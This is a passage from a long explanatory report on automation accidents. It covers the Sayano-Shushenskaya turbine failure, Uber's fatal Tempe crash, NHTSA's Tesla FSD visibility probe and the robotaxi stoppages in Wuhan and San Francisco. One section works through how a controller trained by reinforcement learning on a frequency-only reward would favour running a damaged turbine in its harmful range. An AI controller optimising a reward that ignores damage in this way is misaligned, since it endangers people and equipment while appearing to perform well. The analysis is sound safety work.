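Another station, Bratsk, normally did most of the balancing. JEPIC's *ロシア：サヤノ・シュシェンスコエ水力における爆発事故の調査結果を発表* (2009), a Japanese summary of the findings, puts Bratsk's share at 80 per cent and Sayano-Shushenskaya's at 20. On the evening of 16 August, a fire at Bratsk cut its communication lines to the dispatch centre. The fire alarm sounded at 20:31, and the dispatcher ordered Sayano-Shushenskaya to take over the balancing.

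The station had taken Unit 2 out of service in early August because it was vibrating too much, and was holding it in reserve, according to Power Magazine's *Investigating the Sayano-Shushenskaya Hydro Power Plant Disaster*. At 23:14 the dispatchers started the unit and put it under automatic control as the first turbine to respond. They considered it the most reliable because it had recently been repaired and had a new governor.

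The station's total output swung between about 2,800 and 4,400 MW during the night. Unit 2 had the largest swings of any turbine, and its load changed 12 times between midnight and 02:30. *Научные аспекты техногенной аварии и восстановления Саяно-Шушенской ГЭС* (Федоров and Петреня, 2021), by two engineers who served on the official commissions, reports that the unit crossed the rough range five times before the accident and failed during the sixth pass. At 08:00 Unit 2 was producing 605 MW, within the recommended range. By 08:13 the controller had reduced its output to about 475 MW, and the staff did not object.

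The vibration of the turbine bearing had meanwhile reached 840 micrometres, against a limit of 160. No other turbine exceeded 200. Erpenbeck says the operators had switched off the vibration alarms because they kept sounding. Power Magazine reports that a new monitor was working, but the station had not formally accepted it and staff were not allowed to rely on its data. Kolesnikov describes the monitor as out of service. Whichever account is right, no level of vibration would have stopped the turbine automatically.

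A steel cover closed the top of the turbine and carried the weight of the generator's rotor. Eighty studs, each 8 centimetres thick, held its rim in place. At 08:13 the studs gave way. The cover, runner and rotor, about 1,500 tonnes in all, shot upwards, and water from the reservoir poured into the hall through the hole.

Short circuits then cut the station's own electricity supply, which the staff needed to close the gates at the tops of the water pipes. Workers climbed through the dark and closed them by hand, which took until at least 09:20. About 12 people normally worked a shift in the turbine hall, but more than 100 were there that morning, mostly for repairs. Sixty-five of the dead were maintenance contractors. The same failure would probably have killed far fewer people if only the normal shift had been present.

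### What lifted the turbine

Nobody disputes that the studs were in poor condition. Laboratory staff examined 49 of the 80 and found fatigue cracks in 41, so some accounts report 41 fatigued studs out of 80. Fatigue cracks grow slightly with each cycle of loading until the remaining metal breaks. These had spread through about 65 per cent of the cross-section on average. Another six studs had undamaged threads, so their nuts had either worked loose or never been fitted.

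Rostekhnadzor, Russia's industrial safety regulator, concluded that vibration had weakened the studs until they failed. This explains why Unit 2 broke first, and why it broke after months of heavy shaking. Eight days after the accident, the regulator's head, Nikolai Kutin, had already rejected the idea of a sudden hydraulic shock, according to Interfax's *Watchdog says broken turbine blade, generator gyration not causes of Sayano-Shushenskaya HPP* (2009).

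Hamill objects that broken studs alone would not throw the machine into the air. He estimates that water pressure pushed the cover up with about 2,000 tonnes of force, while the weight of the machine and the flow through the runner pushed down with about 9,000. On these figures the cover would have stayed in place even without studs, as long as the turbine was running normally. His alternative is a form of water hammer, the pressure surge that occurs when moving water stops suddenly:

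1. For some reason, the generator suddenly lost its load.
2. To stop the turbine from speeding up, the governor shut the wicket gates very fast.
3. The water already in the draft tube kept moving away, leaving a cavity of water vapour beneath the runner.
4. Pressure from the river below drove the water back, and it struck the underside of the cover.

The standard formula for water hammer is ΔH = (a/g)ΔV, where ΔH is the rise in pressure expressed as a height of water, a is the speed of a pressure wave in the water (about 900 metres a second), g is the acceleration of gravity, and ΔV is the sudden change in the water's speed. Hamill puts that change at 8.5 metres a second, which gives a pressure rise of about 780 metres of water. Over the 49 square metres of cover inside the gates, that pressure is a force of about 38,000 tonnes for a tenth of a second. Hamill calculates that 80 new studs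 would break at about 23,000 tonnes, so Unit 2 might have failed even with perfect studs.

This hypothesis would explain the violence of the event, the photographs of broken wicket gates pushed upwards and outwards, and the destruction of Units 7 and 9, which the official report did not address. Hamill thinks it very unlikely that fatigue broke the studs of three turbines on the same morning.

Hamill calls his analysis speculative and the 38,000 tonnes an upper limit. He estimates that the cavity forms only if the gates close fully in less than about six seconds, and nobody has published the closing time. Unit 7 is also hard to explain this way because it was producing only 85 MW, so he has to assume that it picked up load from Unit 2 before also shutting down. Erpenbeck attributes the damage to Units 7 and 9 to short circuits during the flood. He also estimates the normal upward force on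 Unit 2's cover at up to 6,500 tonnes, more than three times Hamill's figure. Both men worked from public information, and such a large disagreement makes any argument from the balance of forces uncertain.

In 2015, representatives of RusHydro, the station's owner, again ruled out a shock and blamed long-term vibration. Hamill replies in *Sayano Shushenskaya 2009 Accident Update* that none of the official findings cover the closing time of the gates. The trigger remains unsettled, because fatigue explains the weakness of the studs better than it explains the force that lifted the turbine, and the evidence for Hamill's explanation of that force is incomplete.

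How much the load controller contributed depends on which account is right. In the official account, its commands repeatedly sent the turbine through the range where it vibrated most. If Hamill is right, a change to the governors may have mattered more, because someone could have set them to close the gates faster so that the turbines could follow the load. He has no record of such a change and bases the suggestion on the new governor and a strong incentive to make the change.

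### Maintenance and management

Most of the blame belongs to the people who kept Unit 2 in service. According to Kolesnikov, its vibration was at 93 per cent of the limit after the repairs of early 2009, when it should have been at 38 per cent. The repairers had welded the damaged runner without rebalancing it. The vibration increased fourfold between late April and the accident, and Kolesnikov argues that the station should have shut the turbine down in April or May. The group controller formally entered service months later, although the station had tested it in 2008.

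During 2009, Unit 2 entered the rough range 232 times, for a total of 46 minutes. Unit 4 entered it 490 times, for 98 minutes, yet it vibrated far less. Crossing the range was therefore not enough to ruin a turbine in a few months, but Unit 2 had defects that made each crossing more dangerous.

The courts also focused on people's conduct. In December 2014 a court sentenced the station's director and chief engineer to six years in prison each, and two deputies to more than five. According to the Investigative Committee of Russia, the chief engineer knew that the vibration exceeded the limit but kept the turbine running, and the director had approved an emergency plan that did not cover flooding. The regulator's report also blamed more senior officials. Claims Journal (2009) reports that Kutin called the direct causes essentially technical but considered negligence a major factor.

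The controller's design was still flawed. Its developers could have included the rough range, which had been known for two decades, and a rule against leaving a turbine in that range would have mattered at 08:13. But the rule would not have repaired the studs, and a turbine in good condition would probably have survived the night without it.

### A target that leaves out the damage

The controller kept adjusting the station's output to the grid while the turbine's studs were weakening. The frequency reading did not show the damage, because a turbine with cracked studs delivers the same power as one with sound studs. Each swing in output could weaken the studs further without making the controller's performance look any worse.

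A controller trained by reinforcement learning, a method that engineers have since tried in a working chemical plant, could repeat this. Here are two possible rewards for each second of operation:

- Frequency only: r = −(f − 50)²
- With a wear penalty: r = −(f − 50)² − λz

In these formulas f is the frequency in hertz, z is the number of turbines in the rough range, and λ is a weight that the designers choose. Suppose the controller has to reduce output. It can lower Unit 2 into the rough range and keep the frequency error to 0.01 hertz, or use slower turbines and allow an error of 0.05 hertz. The numbers are invented, but they show how the choice depends on the formula:

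| Reward | Unit 2 enters the rough range | Slower turbines respond |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency only | −0.0001 | −0.0025 |
| Penalty with λ = 0.001 | −0.0011 | −0.0025 |
| Penalty with λ = 0.01 | −0.0101 | −0.0025 |

When the reward depends only on frequency, training favours using Unit 2, whatever the state of its studs. A penalty for running in the rough range changes this only if it is large enough, so the designers have to know that the range is harmful and decide how much frequency error they would accept to avoid it.

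Ignoring a turbine's limits could be a worse problem in a trained controller than it was in the hand-written one. In 2009 dispatchers chose Unit 2 because they thought it was reliable. If Unit 2's new governor made it respond fastest, training could lead a controller to choose the same unit simply because that improved the reward, and no written rule would reveal the preference.

Even the larger penalty measures the danger poorly. Unit 2's visits to the rough range lasted 12 seconds on average, so a penalty on time spent there would have been small. A penalty on the number of visits would have been twice as large for Unit 4 as for Unit 2. A penalty on measured vibration would have singled out Unit 2, but only if the station had connected a sensor that its staff trusted. None of these penalties would have revealed the missing nuts. Erpenbeck says that engineers had generally ignored fatigue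 in stationary bolts like Unit 2's studs, and that inspectors found major cracks at many other stations after the accident. Before 2009, few designers would have thought to include the studs in a reward.

Discovering the problem by trial and error would be dangerous, because a crack doesn't affect the reward until the stud breaks. Training in a simulator avoids this danger, but the simulator has to reproduce the damage. Kuznetsov and colleagues found that a detailed model of the turbine, generator and governor together could produce vibrations, while simpler models did not. A controller trained on one of the simpler models would learn that swinging the load was harmless.

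A system that automatically shuts down the turbine when vibration reaches a set level would be an independent protection layer, unaffected by the controller's reward. The rebuilt station has such a system, with three measurement channels, and Федоров and Петреня describe it as the world's first to form part of a hydroelectric station's protection. Such a system still depends on someone knowing how to stop the turbine safely. If Hamill is right about the gates, an emergency shutdown on the morning of 17 August could have destroyed Unit 2.

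## Learned perception in cars: the Uber test vehicle and Tesla's Full Self-Driving

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's experimental software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The error arose in the software that turned the sensor data into a description of the road, whereas on Lion Air 610 a sensor itself gave a wrong reading. Since 2024, US regulators have investigated a different failure in Tesla's cars, in which glare, fog or dust degraded the camera image and the software warned the driver late or not at all.

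### The Tempe crash

Uber had fitted the car, a large Volvo XC90 SUV, with eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route that Uber's fleet had driven about 50,000 times. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

The software assigned each object to one of four classes (vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or other) and predicted its path from its class and earlier positions. It normally gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It gave no goal to an object classed as "other" and treated it as stationary. It also gave no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but it could use her measured movement to predict that she would cross if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle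 Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's class.

Herzberg was walking from the car's left to its right. The software never classified her as a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
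| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Someone walking at 1.4 metres a second crosses a 3.7-metre lane in under three seconds. Two positions half a second apart would be enough to estimate that movement. But each time the software changed the object's class, it had only one position to work from and could not calculate a speed, so it usually predicted that the object would stay where it was. When it kept one class long enough to build up a history of positions, it predicted that the object, classed as a vehicle or bicycle, would travel along the lane.

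At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the object. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency. Uber had programmed the software to wait one second before braking in such emergencies, so that the car would not brake violently for hazards that did not exist. During that second, the software could check the hazard or the driver could take over. The software did not alert the driver when the delay began.

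Uber had also capped the braking. The software could slow the car at no more than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), and the deceleration could build up by no more than 5 m/s² each second. If braking within these limits could not prevent a collision, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, instead of braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

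By a rough calculation, the car could have stopped in time if it had made a correct prediction at least 2.1 seconds before impact. At its speed of about 44.6 mph, it would have needed about 42 metres to stop within Uber's braking limits, and it covered that distance in 2.1 seconds. At 1.2 seconds before impact, about 22 metres remained. Police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. That leaves almost no margin, and brakes take a moment to reach full force, but immediate full braking would at least have made the impact much slower.

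### The driver and the missing safeguard

The driver was streaming a television show on her phone. During the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console 34 per cent of the time. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact, just before the radar detected Herzberg, and looked up about 1 second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. Investigators found that she would have had a clear view throughout, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

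The NTSB named the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of drivers among the contributing factors. Uber had caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy in the ten months to February 2018, but it checked the in-car videos infrequently, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. According to Fortune (2019), it had also cut the crew of each car from two people to one less than five months before the crash. Like the 737 MAX, the Uber car relied on a person to correct the automation within seconds, and in Tempe that person had long periods with nothing to do.

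The Volvo came from the factory with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not resolve conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and came from the manufacturer, so it is probably optimistic. Still, the factory system was an independent protection layer of the kind described earlier, and Uber disabled it without replacing all its functions.

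### What was learned in Uber's software

The NTSB describes what each part of the system did, but not how Uber built that part. Developers of self-driving cars normally train the classifier, so the changing labels were probably errors by a learned component. The other steps, which discarded the object's history, assigned goals by class, delayed the brakes and capped their force, look like hand-written rules.

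A better classifier or a better tracking rule might have saved Herzberg. If the classifier had consistently labelled her a pedestrian, the software could have predicted her crossing from her movement. Even without a consistent label, it could have detected something moving into the car's path if the tracking rule had kept her earlier positions. The tracking rule is harder to excuse, because classifiers often change their output from one moment to the next, especially for an unusual combination such as a person with a bicycle, and the rule discarded correctly measured positions each time the label changed.

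The NTSB also says that the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians. Uber's managers almost certainly expected jaywalkers, since they trained drivers to watch for them, and drivers told investigators that they met them routinely. As with the missing turbine limits at Sayano-Shushenskaya, people in the organisation knew about the danger, but the software did not account for it.

Uber corrected several of these faults by changing rules. The revised software kept an object's history when its class changed, and it braked as hard as its limits allowed even when a collision was unavoidable. Uber also made Volvo's emergency braking available while Uber's own software was driving. According to Fortune, Uber claimed that the new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. That is plausible, but engineers who know the details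 of an accident can tune software to pass that one test, so the claim is weak evidence of how the software would handle the next unusual pedestrian.

### Tesla's cameras and the check on them

Tesla's Full Self-Driving, or FSD, can steer, accelerate and brake on most roads, but the driver must supervise it. In mid-2021 Tesla began phasing out radar and relying on cameras alone. It also introduced what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, which is supposed to recognise when conditions have degraded the camera image and alert the driver.

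NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2024, after Tesla reported four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of them, in November 2023, a Model Y hit and killed a pedestrian in Rimrock, Arizona, according to ABC News' *US to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed*. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told ABC News that the earlier Autopilot investigation had placed responsibility on the driver, while this one concerned the system's own ability to detect hazards.

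On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. By then the agency had counted nine crashes, with one death and one injury. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage, reports that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

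The NHTSA document that opened the new stage, EA26002, covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and adds six recent incidents for analysis. It extends the concern about the original check to an updated version. Tesla began developing the update on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. Tesla estimated that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though it would not necessarily have prevented them. On Tesla's own analysis, the update would probably have made no difference to the other six.

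Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars do not give a crash rate, because NHTSA has not published how far those cars drove with FSD in poor visibility. The count may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all such crashes uniformly. The office of Senator Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, has pointed out in a letter that a car sends Tesla no data if a crash is severe enough to destroy its communication equipment, so the worst crashes may be the most likely to be missing from the count.

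In a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks about two versions of the check, named "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For both, it requests the size of the training data, the number of examples with fog, glare or dust, and the threshold at which the software reports a problem. These questions imply that the check is itself a learned classifier. If it also relies on the same cameras as the driving software, one patch of glare could cause the driving software to fail and prevent the check from catching that failure, a common-cause failure.

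In the letter, the agency also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. A driver who is looking away from the screen can easily miss a silent yellow message. The agency also asks about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to how well Tesla understood the limits of a camera-only system.

Tesla has consistently said, ABC News reports, that FSD cannot drive by itself and that the driver must be ready to intervene at all times. The agency's letter lists public statements that give a different impression, including a company post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and chief executive Elon Musk's remark that it "can operate in all conditions". Tesla also said in April 2025 that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare. Working from a camera's raw signal can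 preserve detail that ordinary image processing discards, but it cannot recover a vehicle hidden behind dust, or one in a part of the picture where sunlight has driven every pixel to its maximum.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those on photon counting, the radar document and the details of each crash. A search found no public copy of the answers. The latest account found, by Digital Trends in October 2026, describes the investigation as still under way. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* says that NHTSA typically completes such an analysis within 18 months, which would mean by September 2027.

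### Why a poor picture can produce a confident error

A network need not become less certain as its picture gets worse. For example, suppose a detector measures the contrast c where a vehicle's outline would be, from 0 for none to 1 for a clear day. It computes a score s = 10c − 4 and converts it to the probability of a vehicle with the usual formula, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ).

| Conditions | Contrast c | Score s | Probability of a vehicle |
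|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1.0 | 6 | 99.8% |
| Haze | 0.4 | 0 | 50% |
| Thick fog | 0.1 | −3 | 5% |
| Whiteout | 0 | −4 | 2% |

The detector is unsure in haze, but in a whiteout, when the picture contains no information about what is ahead, it gives a 98 per cent probability that the road is empty. The controller would then hold its speed or accelerate. If nearly all the training pictures came from clear weather, the detector's formula was right about them, because in clear weather a patch of road without contrast is empty. Training on those pictures would not have taught the detector to distinguish an empty road from a hidden one.

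Real detectors use millions of features, and their developers can include foggy pictures in the training data, which helps with the kinds of fog in those pictures. But someone has to label the vehicles that are barely visible, and when fog hides a vehicle completely, the picture doesn't show whether the road is empty, so a detector needs a way to output "uncertain" instead of "vehicle" or "empty road".

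### Uncertainty estimates and detectors of unfamiliar input

One way to measure a network's uncertainty is to train several networks on the same task and compare their answers. The networks should agree where the data determine the answer, and may differ elsewhere. A Bayesian neural network can produce a similar spread of answers to the same picture with a single model, because it stores a range of plausible values for each of its adjustable numbers. The controller should be cautious when the spread is wide.

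These methods fail when all the plausible models make the same mistake. Suppose two more detectors use the scores 8c − 3 and 12c − 5. In haze, the three detectors put the probability of a vehicle at 50, 55 and 45 per cent, so a controller could detect the uncertainty and slow down. In a whiteout, they put it at 2, 5 and 1 per cent. All three learned from clear weather that low contrast means no vehicle, so a controller would wrongly treat their agreement as evidence that the road is empty.

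The novelty detector from the first section checks whether the picture is unfamiliar, without using the network's answer. A simple version reduces every training picture to a list of numbers, such as brightness, contrast and edge strength, and records each number's average and typical spread. It raises an alarm when a new picture's numbers are too far from those averages relative to the spread. More advanced versions take their numbers from inside the driving network or train a separate classifier on examples of good and bad pictures, as Tesla appears to have done.

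Such a detector should catch a lens covered in mud. Low sun is harder to catch because it can hide the one vehicle that matters while the rest of the picture stays sharp, so measurements of the whole picture hardly change. Fog can make a busy road look like an empty one, and the training data contain many empty roads.

The designer also has to choose a threshold for the alarm, which is difficult when the danger is rare. Suppose one minute of driving in 10,000 contains dangerous glare, and the detector raises an alarm in 99 per cent of those minutes and in 1 per cent of the harmless ones. In 10,000 minutes it gives about one true alarm and 100 false ones. A person who drives an hour a day would get a false alarm about every second day and a true one about twice a year. Most drivers would learn to ignore it. If the car braked at every alarm, the false ones could cause rear-end collisions. Raising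 the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real dangers. In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for these counts, and for any trade-offs it observed when it reduced false braking in poor visibility.

A second type of sensor avoids part of the problem. Radar works in fog and glare where a camera fails, so a radar echo from a road that looks empty on camera would reveal a disagreement between the sensors, much as the second angle-of-attack sensor now does on the 737 MAX. ABC News notes that nearly all other companies developing autonomous vehicles use radar and laser sensors as well as cameras. But extra sensors do not protect against software that misuses good data. Uber's car had all three types, and in Tempe they supplied the data the software needed.

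### Correcting the estimate while driving

Software can adjust its estimate towards the more dangerous possibilities instead of only raising an alarm. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, tested this on simulated adaptive cruise control. The car used one network to detect vehicles ahead and another to find the lane, and it drove in varied weather.

The method accounts for the different real situations that could produce the same camera estimate. Let M(x) be the set of estimates that the perception software might produce when the true state is x. For an estimate y, the software looks up M⁻¹(y) = {x : y ∈ M(x)}, the set of all true states that could have produced it, and gives the controller the riskiest one. If the camera estimate is 40 metres and experience shows that the true gap could be anything from 25 to 45 metres, the controller acts as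 if the gap were 25 metres.

Nobody can calculate this set exactly for a large network, so Miao and colleagues trained a Bayesian neural network to estimate it from examples. They applied the correction to 45 scenarios in which the original system had violated its safety requirement. With the correction, the system stayed safe in 33 of them (73 per cent) and took 2.8 per cent longer on average to complete the corrected scenarios. The small delay matters because a car could also avoid collisions by not moving.

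The correction failed in the other 12 scenarios, probably because the estimated set did not always contain the true state. Like the network it corrects, the safeguard depends on having examples that cover the situation. The results come entirely from simulation, and experts had to specify in advance which environmental factors matter. A vehicle that the detector misses completely would be harder to allow for than a misjudged distance, because a car whose software assumed a hidden vehicle whenever the road appeared empty could never drive at normal speed.

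### Why one person died at a time

The Tempe and Rimrock crashes each killed one person because each car hit one pedestrian. In Tempe, the SUV's structure protected the driver from injury, and Uber had limited its cars there to 45 mph and kept them off highways. The software error itself did not limit the toll to one, and a group crossing together could have confused the classifier in the same way.

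A crash scene on a motorway puts more people in the path of fast traffic. On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove through a closure on Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. Digital Trends reports that the driver said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active. Nobody has established that poor visibility played a part either. Still, a car that fails to detect such a scene could hit several officers, paramedics or stranded passengers on the road.

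In a bus crash, most of the people at risk are on board. A bus whose perception system misses a stationary lorry could hit it at motorway speed with dozens of passengers sitting or standing without seat belts. Even so, the crash would probably kill ten people only if it were very violent, started a fire or sent the bus off a bridge.

A loaded 36-tonne tanker at 65 mph has about 40 times the kinetic energy of a 2.5-tonne SUV at 39 mph, and its cargo can burn or poison people who were never in its path. Uber was already preparing software for heavy vehicles. According to a footnote in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company ran highway tests with the same Volvo model but with software configured for the dynamics of a truck. Even a smaller fire could be worse in a tunnel, where smoke cannot disperse and vehicles behind the crash block the way out.

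In dense traffic, many cars could make the same error at once. Suppose cars enter a fog bank at 65 mph, or 29 metres a second, and their software detects a stationary vehicle only from 40 metres away. Braking at 7 m/s², each car needs 60 metres to stop, so it hits the vehicle in front at about 37 mph, and the next car may do the same. Human drivers also cause pile-ups in fog, but some of them slow down early and force those behind to slow as well. If most cars ran the same perception software, and it made the same high-confidence error in that fog, none of them might slow down. Such a pile-up remains only a possibility, because the nine crashes in NHTSA's count were separate events and Tesla's cars are still a small share of the traffic on most roads. The risk depends on how widely manufacturers deploy one system.

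## Robotaxi fleets that stopped together in Wuhan and San Francisco

Two robotaxi fleets have each had many cars fail within a few hours, though the cars stopped rather than driving into danger. In San Francisco, Waymo's cars blocked junctions during a power cut on 20 December 2025. In Wuhan, at least 100 driverless taxis belonging to the Chinese technology company Baidu stopped in traffic on 31 March 2026. Nobody has shown that a learned model made an error in either case.

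### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, has its largest Chinese fleet in Wuhan. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) reports more than 1,000 cars there, while TechRadar's *'I was stuck on the overpass with dump trucks all around me'* reports more than 500. That evening, people began telling the police that Apollo Go cars had stopped in the middle of roads and could not move. A traffic officer said that at least 100 cars were affected, according to The Express Tribune's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Some stood in the middle lanes of ring roads, with traffic passing on both sides.

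*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) includes an account from one passenger, Lu Guanggu, whose car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. He could open the doors but stayed inside because of the heavy traffic. Customer service did not answer his calls, and after about half an hour a recorded voice in the car cited a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only after the in-car emergency system responded. The trip, which normally takes 20 minutes, took nearly two hours that evening.

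Videos showed other vehicles rear-ending stopped robotaxis. Police said passengers had left the cars safely and no one was injured, according to Firstpost's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by system failure*.

The police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure", a term that covers almost any fault in the cars, the servers or the network between them. A city transport official promised to publish the findings of an investigation. But by early September Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had repaired, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

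Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, told Wang that a broken link between the cars and Baidu's back-end system was a more likely cause than a fault in the driving software. Lu's account fits this, because his car could still drive itself off the carriageway once the emergency system responded. The recorded message about the network also fits, though it may have been a stock phrase. Another passenger's screen showed an abnormality in the "driving system", which fits less well. This evidence favours Zhu's explanation only slightly.

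TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) reports that other analysts suggested a communication fault or a flaw in the algorithms had triggered a "safe stop". This is compatible with Zhu's view, because the link may have failed first and each car may then have followed a rule to stop where it was. Such a rule could make sense for one car on a quiet street, but its designers may not have considered 100 cars following it at once.

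### China's halt on new permits

In April, China stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles, according to unnamed people quoted in The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Companies could not add robotaxis, start new test projects or expand to new cities. Three government agencies met officials from the cities involved and told local governments to review their operations. Baidu's service in Wuhan stayed suspended, while its rivals Pony AI and WeRide said their existing services were running normally.

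*China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the review ended in late June and that some cities had begun issuing permits again by 23 July. One of the first new permits allowed the company Momenta to run trials in Shenzhen. By early August, passengers could again hail Baidu's cars in three Wuhan districts. On 26 October, *XPENG receives approval for citywide L4 Robotaxi demonstration operations in Guangzhou* (Monika, 2026) reported that the carmaker XPENG had permission to run robotaxi trials with the public throughout Guangzhou.

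The halt therefore lasted about three months and ended without a public explanation of the fault. Regulators may have privately told other operators what went wrong. If they did not, those operators cannot check whether their own fleets have the same weakness.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

The San Francisco stoppages began with a fire at an electricity substation that cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the local utility's customers in the city. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars are supposed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. But sometimes a car first sends a request to a remote employee to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer. The employee gives advice but does not steer the car.

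Waymo (2026), in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, gave this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Cars detect the first dark traffic lights and cross without notable problems |
| About 15:00 | Waymo begins recalling some cars because its own depots are losing power |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up the removal of cars |
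| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

Between noon and 23:00, 829 Waymo cars were in the blacked-out area at some point. They logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car needed outside help to continue. More than 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo notes that some stops had ordinary causes, such as congestion, and that only a manual review could confirm that every car needed help. The total counts stops, and many cars must have stopped more than once, but city agencies and news outlets have since described it as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

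Waymo wrote in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests had created a backlog. It had introduced the confirmation step as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and the step had worked in smaller power cuts.

A backlog of this kind can appear suddenly. In an invented example, 20 remote employees each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. At 35 requests a minute, the waits are short. At 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 cars every minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the last will wait another seven and a half minutes. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. Some stopped robotaxis also blocked others, which can cause more stops.

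Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having trouble. According to Waymo's timeline, the delay was 55 minutes. The company also had earlier warnings. Its cars had been meeting dark traffic signals since noon, and its depots were losing power by 15:00.

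Some experts initially suspected that the power cut had disrupted mobile phone service and cut the cars off from their remote staff. Waymo later attributed the stoppage to the volume of requests. Hiring more staff would not help cars that cannot reach them, so the two problems need different fixes.

### Complaints from the emergency services

The city's emergency services had trouble with the cars and with reaching Waymo. A 911 emergency dispatcher waited 53 minutes on Waymo's first-responder phone line. The city's dispatchers called the line 31 times in all, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

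At least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency crews, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the power cut. At least 63 cars needed manual retrieval, and first responders moved at least two of them. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's Department of Emergency Management, complained that first responders were becoming "default roadside assistance".

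Waymo apologised at a city hearing in March 2026, and its representative Sam Cooper took full responsibility for the communication gaps. But the company had argued in a January filing that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the state's rulemaking to address. That argument is hard to accept given the delayed ambulance. Waymo representatives also declined to tell the hearing how long disabled cars had blocked traffic, information that would help show how serious the danger was.

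Waymo blamed the slow telephone line on the same surge in requests that had delayed its cars. This was a common-cause failure, and it meant first responders lost their usual way of getting a stopped car moved when they needed it most. If Zhu is right about Wuhan, a similar failure happened there, because the broken link that stopped the cars would also have prevented remote staff from moving them.

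### What the cars shared

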